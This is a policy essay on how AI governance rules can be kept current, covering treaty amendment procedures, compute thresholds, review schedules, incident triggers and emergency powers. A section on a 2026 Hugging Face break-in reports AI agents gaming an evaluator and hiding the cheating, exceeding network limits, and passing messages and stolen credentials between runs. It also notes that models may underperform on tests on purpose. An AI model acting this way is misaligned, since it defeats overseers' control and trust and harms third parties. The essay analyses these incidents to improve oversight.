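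The convention's Article XV has a slow procedure for amending the main text and a faster one for changing the list. An amendment to the main text fails if a single party votes against it, and every party that votes for it must also ratify it. For the list, any party can send a proposed change to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty. The OPCW's Director-General evaluates the proposal within 60 days, and its Executive Council, a group of 41 member governments, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving it. Parties then have 90 days to object. If nobody objects, the recommendation stands. Otherwise, all the parties decide at their next annual conference, by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus. An approved change normally binds every party 180 days after the Director-General announces it.

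The first change to the list went as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | A Novichok poisons Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England |
| 4 April 2018 | Guatemala raises the possibility of changing the annex |
| 30 June 2018 | The same agent poisons two people in nearby Amesbury, one of whom dies |
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of Novichoks |
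| 30 November 2018 | Russia submits a rival proposal in five parts |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the joint proposal |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council rejects the Russian proposal |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the joint proposal, and Burundi objects to the rejection of Russia's |
| September 2019 | Russia drops the part of its proposal that OPCW staff thought did not meet the treaty's criteria |
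| 27 November 2019 | The annual conference adopts both proposals by consensus |
| 10 December 2019 | The Director-General notifies all parties |
| 7 June 2020 | The new list takes effect |

*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes most of these steps, and the last two dates come from the OPCW (2020).

The change took effect 27 months after the Salisbury attack and almost 20 months after the formal proposal. Without objections, it could have taken effect in about October 2019, roughly eight months earlier. Russia could delay the listing but had no veto, and the delay led to a longer list, with one more Novichok agent and two families of an unrelated type of nerve agent, all from Russia's proposal.

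Governments lost far more time before the procedure started. The list stayed the same for 23 years, and no one proposed a change until an attack prompted it. A faster procedure would not have helped while governments preferred to keep quiet about what they knew. They could keep quiet about AI for the same reason if an intelligence agency discovers a dangerous ability it wants to use.

The broad ban in the main text already covered Novichoks, so adding them to the list only brought in the duties to declare them and accept inspections. In August 2020, two months after the new list took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent that was not on the list but was still covered by the ban. Kelle concludes that lists are an inherently limited way to put a general ban into practice, and suggests that governments reaffirm the ban itself.

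An AI treaty could likewise combine a general duty with a list. It might forbid anyone to train or release a model they have good reason to think could cause mass deaths, and use a compute threshold only to decide who must report and accept inspectors. A developer that stayed just below the threshold would still break the law if its model was dangerous. But this duty would be harder to apply than the one on chemical weapons because it could not depend on the developer's purpose. Someone who makes a nerve agent to kill people has an unlawful purpose, whereas AI developers have lawful ones and may sincerely disagree with a regulator about the danger.

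Even when a change binds countries automatically, they still have to update their own laws. Australia had to amend its regulations, according to ASNO's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*, and met the deadline of 7 June 2020. This was easy because nobody in Australia made or used the chemicals concerned. A country with a large AI industry would find it much harder to write a lower training limit into its law.

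### The EU's compute threshold

The EU can change its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP without passing a new law. Article 51 of the AI Act tells the European Commission to update the number when necessary, through what EU law calls a delegated act:

1. The Commission drafts the change and consults experts from the member states. Normally it also asks the public for comments.
2. The Commission adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit.
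3. Either of them can block it within three months, and either can extend this period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to do so, and the Council needs a qualified majority, which is a large majority of governments representing most of the EU's population.
4. If neither objects, the change becomes law throughout the EU.

Parliament or the Council can also take the power away from the Commission at any time. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless one of them objects.

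As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold. When negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, very few models besides OpenAI's GPT-4 were thought to exceed it, but by mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30.

There are reasonable arguments for raising or lowering the threshold. Many models above it are no longer close to the frontier, yet their developers carry duties that legislators designed for the leading developers, so it could go up. It could also go down, because developers can now build more capable models with the same amount of computation.

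Which argument is right depends on whether the law is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day or any model above a certain level of danger. Choosing between these aims is a political decision, even though updating the threshold looks technical. The Act leans towards the first aim, since it directs the Commission to keep the threshold in line with "the state of the art", although a model doesn't become safer when a competitor builds a stronger one.

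Two provisions limit the harm from a badly placed threshold. Providers of models above it can contest the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. Like the general ban on chemical weapons, these provisions cover some cases that the threshold misclassifies.

The Commission has used delegated acts on other subjects, and a dispute over energy shows how long they take and how much they let the Commission decide. A 2020 EU law defined sustainable investment in general terms and left the detailed criteria to the Commission. On 31 December 2021 the Commission sent experts a draft that classed some gas and nuclear power as sustainable. Its own advisory group criticised the draft, but the Commission adopted the act in March 2022. In July, 278 members of the European Parliament voted to block it, short of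 the 353 votes needed, and 328 voted against blocking it. The act applied from 1 January 2023, a year after the first draft.

### California's yearly review

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It puts the heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The state's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend any changes to the legislature. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before they train a model that the law will apply to them.

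The department can't change anything itself. Both houses of the legislature have to pass a bill, which the governor can veto. A bill that passes in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, a year after the recommendation, though two-thirds of each house could vote to put it into effect immediately. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency change its compute threshold by regulation, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after the industry campaigned hard against it.

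SB 53 leaves the decision to elected politicians, but the recommendation they receive is public, which puts some pressure on them to respond. They can still ignore it, and a busy legislature can do so without anyone having to defend the old number. Lawmakers could fix this by having the recommendation take effect after six months unless they vote it down, which would bring California's procedure close to the EU's.

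### A code that companies choose to sign

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are broad. For example, providers of the riskiest models must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but the Act contains little detail on how. That detail is in a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2024 and involved nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society. The experts published the code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline and three weeks before the duties began.

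Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign must show compliance another way and can expect more questions from the AI Office. Under the Act, the Office should encourage revisions of the code as standards emerge. Neither Parliament nor the Council has to approve a new version, so the drafters could in principle add a new kind of test within months.

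The code's weakness is that it depends on companies' consent, which gave its drafters a reason to avoid anything that would drive away the companies they most wanted to bind. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code also lets each company define the level of risk it considers acceptable, subject to the Office's oversight. Revising the code can improve how developers measure risk, but doesn't settle who decides how much risk is acceptable.

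### Rules that expire

A sunset clause ends a rule or power on a set date unless legislators renew it. This suits a new technology because the people who review the rules will know more than the people who first wrote them. It also means that anyone who wants to keep the rule or power has to make the case for it.

American experience suggests that legislators don't always use a law's expiry date to reconsider it. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave investigators new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two until March 2020, when they lapsed because Congress and President Trump could not agree on a new version. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress took no action to extend it.

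These cases are too few to prove a pattern, but they fit what one would expect. Security agencies lobbied hard to keep their powers, while the gun industry only had to prevent a vote. If a limit on AI training had an expiry date, AI companies would be in the gun industry's position, because they would only need to delay renewal until the limit expired.

An expiry date therefore seems safer for some rules than for others. Governments can restore a reporting duty that lapses by accident, though they lose some information in the meantime, but if a limit on dangerous training lapses, a developer may finish the run before they can act. Such a limit could become stricter by default instead of expiring, as with the automatic yearly reduction suggested above for an agreement between the United States and China.

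### Private regulators with a public licence

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, proposed a more radical way to keep rules up to date in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Governments would set target outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to write detailed rules and check that companies follow them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which. Governments would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients missed the targets.

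Private regulators are attractive because they could change a test as soon as it stopped working and could pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models. They would also compete to find cheaper ways to reach the same outcome. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have set up licensed private bodies of this kind and given some legal protection to developers they certified, but it did not pass that year.

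Shipping already has a similar system, in which private companies called classification societies write detailed rules for building ships and inspect them for a fee. In 2010 the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted goals for large oil tankers and bulk carriers, including a design life of at least 25 years in North Atlantic conditions. The societies decide how thick the steel must be, and IMO's auditors check whether their rules meet the goals. By 2016 the auditors had approved the rules of 12 societies. Setting up the system took six years, but the societies can now revise their rules without a new treaty.

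A shipowner who dislikes one classification society's demands can move to another, so a strict society risks losing business. In December 1999 the tanker *Erika*, which the Italian society RINA had certified as seaworthy, broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. French courts later convicted RINA of negligence.

This problem would be worse in AI because regulators would have so few customers. If five frontier developers each hired a regulator, losing one client could put that regulator out of business. A government could assign regulators to developers, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution auditors, but the regulators would then have less reason to compete.

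The plan also needs outcomes that governments can measure. They can measure common harms such as fraud or biased hiring decisions, but they can't use outcomes to judge how well a regulator prevents a catastrophe that has never happened, because careless and excellent regulators would both have perfect records until one occurred. For those risks, governments would have to inspect the private regulators' methods, which would require much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to save them from hiring.

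### Can officials loosen the rules just as easily?

The main objection to all these procedures is that they make rules as easy to weaken as to tighten. Industry lobbyists are well placed to influence a technical committee that few journalists follow. A related objection is that officials end up making law. The EU's decision on gas and nuclear power supports both objections. The Commission used a list of technical criteria to settle whether gas counts as sustainable, one of the most contested questions in European energy policy. It did so against the advice of its own advisers and with fewer than half of Parliament's members voting in favour.

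Slow procedures don't reliably protect strict rules either, because they only delay a majority that wants looser ones. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, even though this required the full legislative process. Governments weakened the shipping framework before it became law.

A fixed compute limit also weakens as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, as in the earlier example of the US-Chinese agreement, the limit would become about six times looser in 20 months, the time the Novichok listing took. A procedure that makes all changes difficult would therefore favour developers who want to go faster.

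One safeguard is to make rules harder to loosen than to tighten. Suppose a board of 35 governments could lower the training limit by a simple majority but needed three-quarters to raise it. It would then take 18 members to block a lower limit but only nine to block a higher one. This would also make mistaken rules harder to undo, and early rules are the most likely to be mistaken. It would make sense to reserve the three-quarters requirement for limits meant to prevent irreversible harm and let a simple majority cut paperwork. Somebody would also have to decide which changes count as loosening, which isn't always obvious. For example, replacing a compute threshold with a test of abilities would exempt some models and cover others.

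Legislators can also limit the powers they delegate. Under the EU's treaties, a delegated act may change only "non-essential elements" of a law, and the law must define the aims and scope of the power. American courts may be stricter. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that a decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, was not law that American courts could enforce. This was partly because treating it as law would raise serious doubts about whether Congress can delegate lawmaking to an international body. If the United States joined an AI treaty, Congress would therefore do well to authorise an American agency in advance to turn changes to the annex into regulations.

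Publicity offers only limited protection against weaker rules. A treaty could require the expert panel to publish its opinion before the rules are loosened, much as the ozone treaty already bases adjustments on expert assessments. But the advisers publicly criticized the EU's plan for gas, and the Commission went ahead anyway. Their criticism did give opponents in Parliament a better case, which might be enough to change the result of a closer vote.

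The most useful protection may be to put the acceptable level of risk in the main text and let officials change only the numbers that keep risk at that level. They could then lower a compute limit as training became more efficient without deciding again how much risk the public should bear. To raise the limit, they would have to show that risk would stay within the agreed level. Nobody can yet measure catastrophic risk well enough to make this a precise test, but officials would at least have to defend a looser limit on grounds of safety rather than cost or competition.

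### The procedures compared

| Procedure | Speed | Consent needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full treaty amendment | 26 months for HFCs, and longer for countries that ratified late | Each country ratifies for itself | Countries that don't ratify are not bound |
| Ozone adjustment | About 14 months for HCFCs | Consensus, or two-thirds with majorities of developing and developed countries | Can't add a new chemical |
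| Tacit acceptance in shipping | 31 months for the security rules, including more than 18 after adoption | Two-thirds of those voting, then silence from most parties | Opponents can prevent adoption, and objectors can opt out |
| Change to the chemical weapons list | Almost 20 months for Novichoks | No objections, or a decision by the annual conference | One objection can cause months of delay |
| EU delegated act | A year for gas and nuclear power; apparently not yet used for the compute threshold | The Commission, if neither Parliament nor the Council blocks it | Officials can settle political questions as if they were technical |
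| SB 53 review | About a year after a recommendation, if legislators act promptly | Both houses and normally the governor | Legislators can ignore the recommendation |
| EU code of practice | Just over nine months for the first version | Each company decides whether to sign | Companies can refuse |
| Sunset clause | Ends the rule on a date known in advance | A new vote to keep the rule | A good rule can lapse through inaction |
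| Regulatory market | Six years to set up for ship construction; untested for frontier AI | Government sets outcomes, and licensed regulators write the rules | Companies can shop for a lenient regulator, and nobody can measure rare catastrophes |

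## Setting the timetable, the triggers and the emergency powers

Of the procedures just compared, the fastest that changed binding rules took about a year. Whether that is too slow depends on how quickly AI changes, and so does whether expert assessments are too far apart.

### How much changes between assessments

The UN panel's report cites one study, by METR, which found that the length of "certain software tasks" that leading AI systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. Newspapers reported this more broadly, as a finding by the panel that the complexity of AI tasks doubles at that rate. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it, and counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds at about half of them.

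If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *T*/*d* in *T* months. The table uses *d* = 7 for the lower figure and *d* = 4 for the higher one.

| Time between assessments | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Six to seven years, a typical IPCC cycle | 10 to 21 | About 1,200-fold to 2 million-fold |
| Three years, one term of the UN panel | 5 to 9 | 35-fold to 512-fold |
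| One year | 1.7 to 3 | 3.3-fold to 8-fold |
| Four months | 0.6 to 1 | 1.5-fold to 2-fold |
| Thirty days | 0.14 to just under 0.25 | 10% to 19% |

If the leading models can do one working day's programming when a report comes out, they could do between three and eight days' work a year later, depending on the rate of progress. After an IPCC cycle, they could do about five years' work at the slower rate and more than 8,000 years' work at the faster one. The last figure is absurd, which is a good reason not to extend the trend that far. But even the slower rate would make a six-year-old assessment useless as a guide to what models can do. The IPCC can work on a long cycle because the physics of the climate stays the same between reports.

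Task length is an incomplete measure. A model that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a day may be reliable only on much shorter ones. The measure covers software, where answers are fairly easy to check, and progress in other fields may be slower. It also omits how many agents a company runs and what systems they can access, although a mediocre agent with the passwords to a power station could do more harm than a far more capable one without them.

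Tests also become less useful as models improve. According to the UN panel's report, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Such a test can separate good models from better ones in one annual report and be nearly useless by the next. The panel adds that models may recognise a test and do worse on purpose, so a flat score does not prove that progress has stopped.

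Still, the measure is good enough to set a timetable. If governments want an update at least every time task length doubles, they need one every four months at the faster rate. They could also use the measure to trigger reviews, with one due whenever task length has doubled since the last review, and at least once a year in case the measure breaks down.

Only some of the rules need to change that often. Tests may need replacing every few months and a compute threshold every year, but people's views on how much risk is acceptable are unlikely to change with each new model.

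### How a fixed compute threshold weakens

The earlier examples of a compute limit becoming less effective assumed that training efficiency triples every year. That is close to the 2024 finding of Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012 (95% confidence interval: five to fourteen months).

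EU negotiators agreed on the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, it halves four and a half times in three years. A model trained just below the threshold in December 2026 could then match one that would have needed about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in December 2023. The confidence interval for the halving time gives a range from 6 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

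Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023, and the current rate is probably faster. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that estimate covers more than training efficiency, so it can't directly replace the older figure. If the halving time has fallen from eight months to four, a fixed threshold now loosens eightfold each year instead of 2.8-fold.

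In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues allow for this by setting a low threshold for their ban. Their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025. At the eight-month rate, developers could match V3 within the limit after about 13 months, so the margin would have gone by about September 2026, before any government had signed the agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at the limit will become more capable, "potentially much more", before an agreement takes effect. Their draft would also restrict research into better algorithms and have inspectors watch medium-sized training runs for signs of progress.

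The council could also keep lowering the limit. To offset an eight-month halving time, it would have to divide the limit by 2.8 every year, and after a little over two years the limit would fall to 10²³ FLOP. On the assumptions used earlier, 100 H100 chips could exceed that in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 such chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A falling limit would therefore work for a few years, after which inspectors would have to find clusters that they probably can't. Governments would need to use those years to develop other controls, such as chips that report how they are being used.

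### Reviews on fixed dates

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. In July, the panel planned to produce thematic briefs in the meantime, on subjects such as the environment, child safety and whether existing governance measures work. It then changed its plans to address the break-in at Hugging Face first.

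The International AI Safety Report works in a similar way. Full reports came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with short updates on capabilities in October 2025 and on safeguards in November 2025. Short updates let experts revise the parts that have changed without reopening the whole text. An international body could publish a few pages every four months on the measurements its rules depend on, such as task length, training efficiency and the number of serious incidents.

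Fixed dates are particularly useful for harms that build up slowly. In the United Nations report, the panel links flattering chatbots to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. Few people would call any one of these incidents an international emergency, so a body that responded only to emergencies might never examine them. Fixed dates also make it harder for a government to avoid a subject by arguing that the time is not right.

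### What should start an early review

A trigger is an event or measurement that starts a review or rule change outside the normal schedule. Article 90 of the EU AI Act sets out one that depends on experts' judgement. The EU's scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk rules. The panel must give its reasons. The Commission may then use its enforcement powers or do nothing. A deadline for a public reply, say two weeks, would make an alert harder to ignore.

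The World Health Organization's rules for disease outbreaks rely less on one group's judgement. A country must notify WHO within 24 hours if it judges that an outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: its effects are serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. WHO's Director-General consults an emergency committee and decides whether to declare an international emergency.

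The main attraction of these questions is that a country can answer them before anyone knows exactly what is happening. A trigger still achieves little if the people who receive the warning hesitate. Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, by which time almost 1,000 people had died.

A similar test for AI could use three conditions that Bengio named in a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. He said control could fail when an AI has a goal its developers did not intend, is capable of pursuing it, and operates in an environment that lets it do so. The test could require developers to report any incident in which at least two of the three were present. Inspectors would then learn of failed escape attempts by AI agents as well as successful ones.

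Capability tests can warn of danger before anything goes wrong. Leading developers already use capability thresholds to decide when to restrict a model, but the UN panel points out that these companies choose the thresholds themselves, without outside verification. An international body would have to set its own thresholds and keep the test questions private, since models can memorise published answers.

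The body would also have to set the trigger for a review well below the capability level it wants to guard against, because changing a rule takes time. Suppose governments want stricter rules in force before models can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and a rule change takes a year. If the trigger were set at 40 hours, the rules would arrive a year late. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold in that year, so the review must start when models can do five-hour tasks. If it doubles every seven months, the review can start when they can do tasks of about 12 hours.

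### False alarms

An early trigger will often be wrong. Suppose inspectors receive 1,000 reports a year and only ten concern a serious danger. A quick check flags nine of those ten, but it also flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Only nine of the roughly 59 alarms are real, even though the check classifies about 95% of the reports correctly.

If a different team repeats the check and makes mistakes independently at the same rates, about eight real alarms and two or three false ones will remain. Most of the remaining alarms are then worth acting on, but the two checks together miss two dangers instead of one. This is a good reason to start an investigation after an alarm and to impose costly restrictions only after a second team confirms it. The teams' mistakes will be less independent if both rely on the developer's account.

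False alarms also make people less willing to respond to later alarms. Companies may report fewer incidents if every report leads to a week of questions and bad publicity. The body could encourage reporting by keeping reports of minor incidents confidential and imposing heavier penalties on companies that hide an incident than on those that admit one.

### The thirty-day clause in the MIRI draft

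Emergency powers let somebody act before a review has finished. The MIRI draft gives them to the Director-General of the technical body, who can immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research "where inaction poses a security risk". The change expires after thirty days unless the council approves it. Each council member has a veto, so the United States or China could block that approval alone.

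The clause therefore favours the old rule. If the Director-General has tightened a limit, a government that wants it loosened only has to withhold its approval. It might not even have to wait thirty days, because the draft also gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues comment that the body's rapid decisions would be subject to that veto, so it is unclear whether the thirty days are guaranteed.

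Another provision limits the damage if an emergency limit lapses. Any training run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so each country could still block the other's individual runs. The technical body could also order a pause in a run, or a whole class of runs, until it judged them safe. Disagreement therefore usually stops a large training run. But these protections don't cover clusters too small to need monitoring. If the Director-General cut the unmonitored limit from 16 chips to eight and the change lapsed, people could go back to using 16 without asking anyone.

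The simplest alternative is to reverse the default, so that an emergency change continues until the whole council votes to end it. This could make emergencies permanent. American presidents have renewed a national emergency over Iran every year since 1979, without needing the consent of Congress. In an AI agreement, one rival could keep a limit in place long after the danger had passed because the limit hurt the other's industry more.

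| What happens to a stricter limit after thirty days | If one council member wants to keep it and the other doesn't | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| It ends unless both approve it, as in the draft | It ends | One government can restore a dangerous rule by doing nothing |
| It continues until both vote to end it | It continues indefinitely | One government can prolong a false emergency |
| It continues for up to six months unless both vote to end it | It continues for up to six months | A mistaken limit can last half a year |

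A six-month limit seems the best of these for dangers that nobody could reverse. It gives investigators time to find out what happened, and both governments know when the restriction will end. The Director-General should need new evidence to renew the restriction, since otherwise it could be extended for years. An emergency change that loosened a limit should still end after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

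### The break-in at Hugging Face

The events of summer 2026 test all three layers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions between May and July, exchanged messages across runs meant to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They then broke into Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* cites Hugging Face's later analysis, which dates the hacking to 9–13 July and counts more than 17,600 hacking actions.

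| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May to July | Agents get round restrictions inside OpenAI |
| 1 July | The UN panel publishes its first report |
| 9–13 July | Agents hack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI confirms that its models did it |
| 28 July | OpenAI reports that the models also got into four accounts on four other services |
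| 2 August | The EU AI Office gains its enforcement powers |
| 21 September | The UN panel publishes its brief |
| 9 October | The EU's scientific panel holds a special meeting |

Hugging Face first announced the attack in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), where it wrote that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack. The company also told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI (2026) explained that the agents were trying to solve a hacking test and guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers. They found a previously unknown flaw in software that was supposed to let them install packages without reaching the open internet.

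No international limit changed as a result, because no international body had set one. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists the responses as questions from the US Congress, an industry pledge, disclosures by two other labs and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. State attorneys general also told OpenAI to keep its records, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. None of these responses brought a new rule into force. The AI Office gained powers that August, but legislators had fixed the date two years earlier.

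The scheduled reviews were badly timed. The UN panel published its annual report eight days before the hacking began. The panel correctly warned that AI agents were already violating instructions, but it could not warn anyone about OpenAI's tests because it had no access to them. If it had waited for its next annual report, governments would not have had its analysis until about ten months after the break-in.

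An incident trigger could have worked much earlier. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had spent weeks exploiting the company's own testing systems before they reached Hugging Face. They had found a way to leave messages for later agents and used it to swap stolen credentials and hacking methods. If OpenAI had had to report any agent that got round a restriction, inspectors might have arrived in May or June. This assumes that the company noticed and understood what the agents were doing, so a reporting rule also needs to require companies to monitor agents during tests.

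Even a trigger that took effect only after the break-in would have saved time. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. It is unclear how far that promise covers an internal test, and one of the two OpenAI models was a prototype that the company never meant to release. An international rule could explicitly cover internal models and require the report to be sent to every government whose companies might be affected.

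Emergency powers would have made less difference to the attack itself. Hugging Face detected and stopped the agents on its own systems, and OpenAI later shut down and encrypted the prototype. For the first days after the attack, an outside authority would not have known which company to instruct unless OpenAI had told it. Once it knew, it could have made OpenAI preserve the evidence. It could also have warned the owners of the other services, whose accounts OpenAI did not mention publicly until 15 days after the hacking ended, and ordered other developers to check their test environments. Those checks would have been useful because two of the developers turned out to have had incidents too.

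The MIRI draft's clause would not have helped with most of this, because it lets the Director-General change limits on training, chips and research but doesn't provide for disconnecting a test or warning a victim. Its time limit would also have been too short. An emergency change made on 21 July would have lapsed on 20 August, a month before the UN panel published its brief, so the council would have had to decide without the brief.

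A halt to all frontier training would have been excessive on the evidence available that July. Scientific American describes the disclosed damage as limited: the intruder reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models. Stopping similar tests until developers had closed the route to the internet would have dealt with the immediate danger and caused little disruption.

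### What a faster review loses

The brief came out 70 days after the hacking ended, which is quick for a panel of 40 people. Going much faster would have been risky. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and then had to correct what it had said about the length of the attack, the datasets and the role of third parties. A panel that published in the first two weeks would probably have repeated some of these mistakes.

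The panel labelled its brief an advance unedited version and promised to list earlier versions alongside any updates. This is a sensible way to publish early if readers can see what changed, but it could not make up for a lack of access. The panel relied on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that METR's review was short and covered only a specific set of questions, so nobody outside OpenAI had fully investigated the causes.

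Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, also question why the panel picked this incident first and why it treated a familiar failure of security and oversight as a new kind of risk. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because they had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and no effective barrier to cheating. They argue that liability for corporate misbehaviour is already enough reason to act, so the case for action need not rely on contested claims about catastrophe.

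Incident triggers can lead the experts to study whichever recent event was most dramatic, which is a real problem, but fixed dates for other subjects help to correct it. The argument for relying on liability instead of studying how the agents behaved is less convincing, because a court would also need to know what they did and whether OpenAI could have foreseen it. The panel points out that some losses might be too large for any single firm to cover. Compensation is also little use against irreversible harm.

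Tucker and colleagues make a stronger point when they warn against reading an agent's written reasoning as a record of human-like motives. The panel describes agents as having "willingly" risked their reward for the good of the group, but what a model writes may not reveal why it acted. However, the panel also had evidence from the agents' actions, which show that they got round restrictions and hid their cheating, whatever one calls the cause.

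Air accident investigators balance speed and care well by reporting in two stages. Under the International Civil Aviation Organization's rules, they send a preliminary, mostly factual report within 30 days of a serious crash and try to finish the full report within a year. They investigate to prevent accidents, and others decide who is to blame. An AI body could do the same, issuing a factual notice after 30 days and explaining the causes once investigators have seen the records. For Hugging Face, the notice would have been due on 12 August. Keeping liability separate would also let engineers speak more freely, though Tucker and colleagues might reasonably worry that governments would stop at the technical report.

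### Acting before the evidence is clear

UN News (2026) reports that in July Guterres told governments "do not wait", because the further AI advances without shared rules, the less say they will have in the outcome. This is sound advice about building institutions, which take years to set up, but it is less helpful to an official deciding whether to shut down a model based on one alarming report.

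A measure that would prevent a harm is worth taking when the probability of the harm is greater than the cost of the measure divided by the cost of the harm. Suppose an attack would cause $10 billion of damage. If disconnecting a model for three days costs $10 million, the official should disconnect it when the chance of an attack is above 0.1%. If a six-month halt costs $1 billion, the chance has to be above 10%. In the earlier example, about nine of the 59 alarms were real, or 15%, so after the first check a three-day disconnection would be easy to justify and a six-month halt only barely justified.

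The official should also consider what could happen during a delay. If investigators will know the answer in a week and nothing serious can happen before then, it makes sense to wait. Waiting is much more dangerous when a developer is about to release a model's weights for anyone to download, because no one can recall the copies afterwards.

Nobody can put numbers on the worst outcomes. The UN panel's brief, for example, does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or how soon it might happen. Some people conclude that the evidence is too thin to justify restricting AI, while others think governments should not take a risk they can't measure. Restrictions also have drawbacks. The panel's July report describes AI that has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that causes blindness. A limit on frontier training would not shut that system down, but it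 might delay the next one.

Governments can make these disputes easier to handle by agreeing in advance how much evidence each measure needs. The less a measure costs and the easier it is to undo, the less evidence they should ask for. One possible scale is:

| Measure | Evidence needed to start it | How long it lasts without a new decision |
|---|---|---|
| Make a developer keep records and answer questions | One credible report | Until the developer has answered |
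| Disconnect a model or stop a test | A finding by technical staff that serious harm could happen within days | Three days |
| Tighten a training limit | An incident or test result that a second team has confirmed | Six months |
| Adopt a lasting rule | A full assessment by the expert panel | Until the next scheduled review |

The time limits are judgements, and three days might prove too short to examine a complicated model. The scale also depends on getting some warning. The break-in at Hugging Face did limited damage, and governments learned a good deal from it, but the first incident of another kind might be irreversible. An incident trigger would then come too late, so for those dangers the body would have to rely on capability tests, with thresholds low enough to leave time for a response.

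## Holding the body to account

Inspectors who can disconnect a model for three days and panels that publish quickly will sometimes make mistakes. In 2007 the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship in which someone has to explain their conduct to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. A charter therefore has to specify who the body answers to, what it answers for, and what consequences it can face.

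The EU's rules on fining AI developers establish who the European Commission answers to, for what, and with what consequences. The EU's Court of Justice reviews whether a fine is lawful and the right size, and can cancel, reduce or increase it. A charter that only requires a body to report to governments establishes who it answers to, but not for what or with what consequences.

Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, who study international politics, pointed out in 2005 that some people want a body to answer to those who gave it power, and others to those it affects. The difference matters for the draft by Scher and colleagues because it would give the United States and China the power but apply its limits everywhere.

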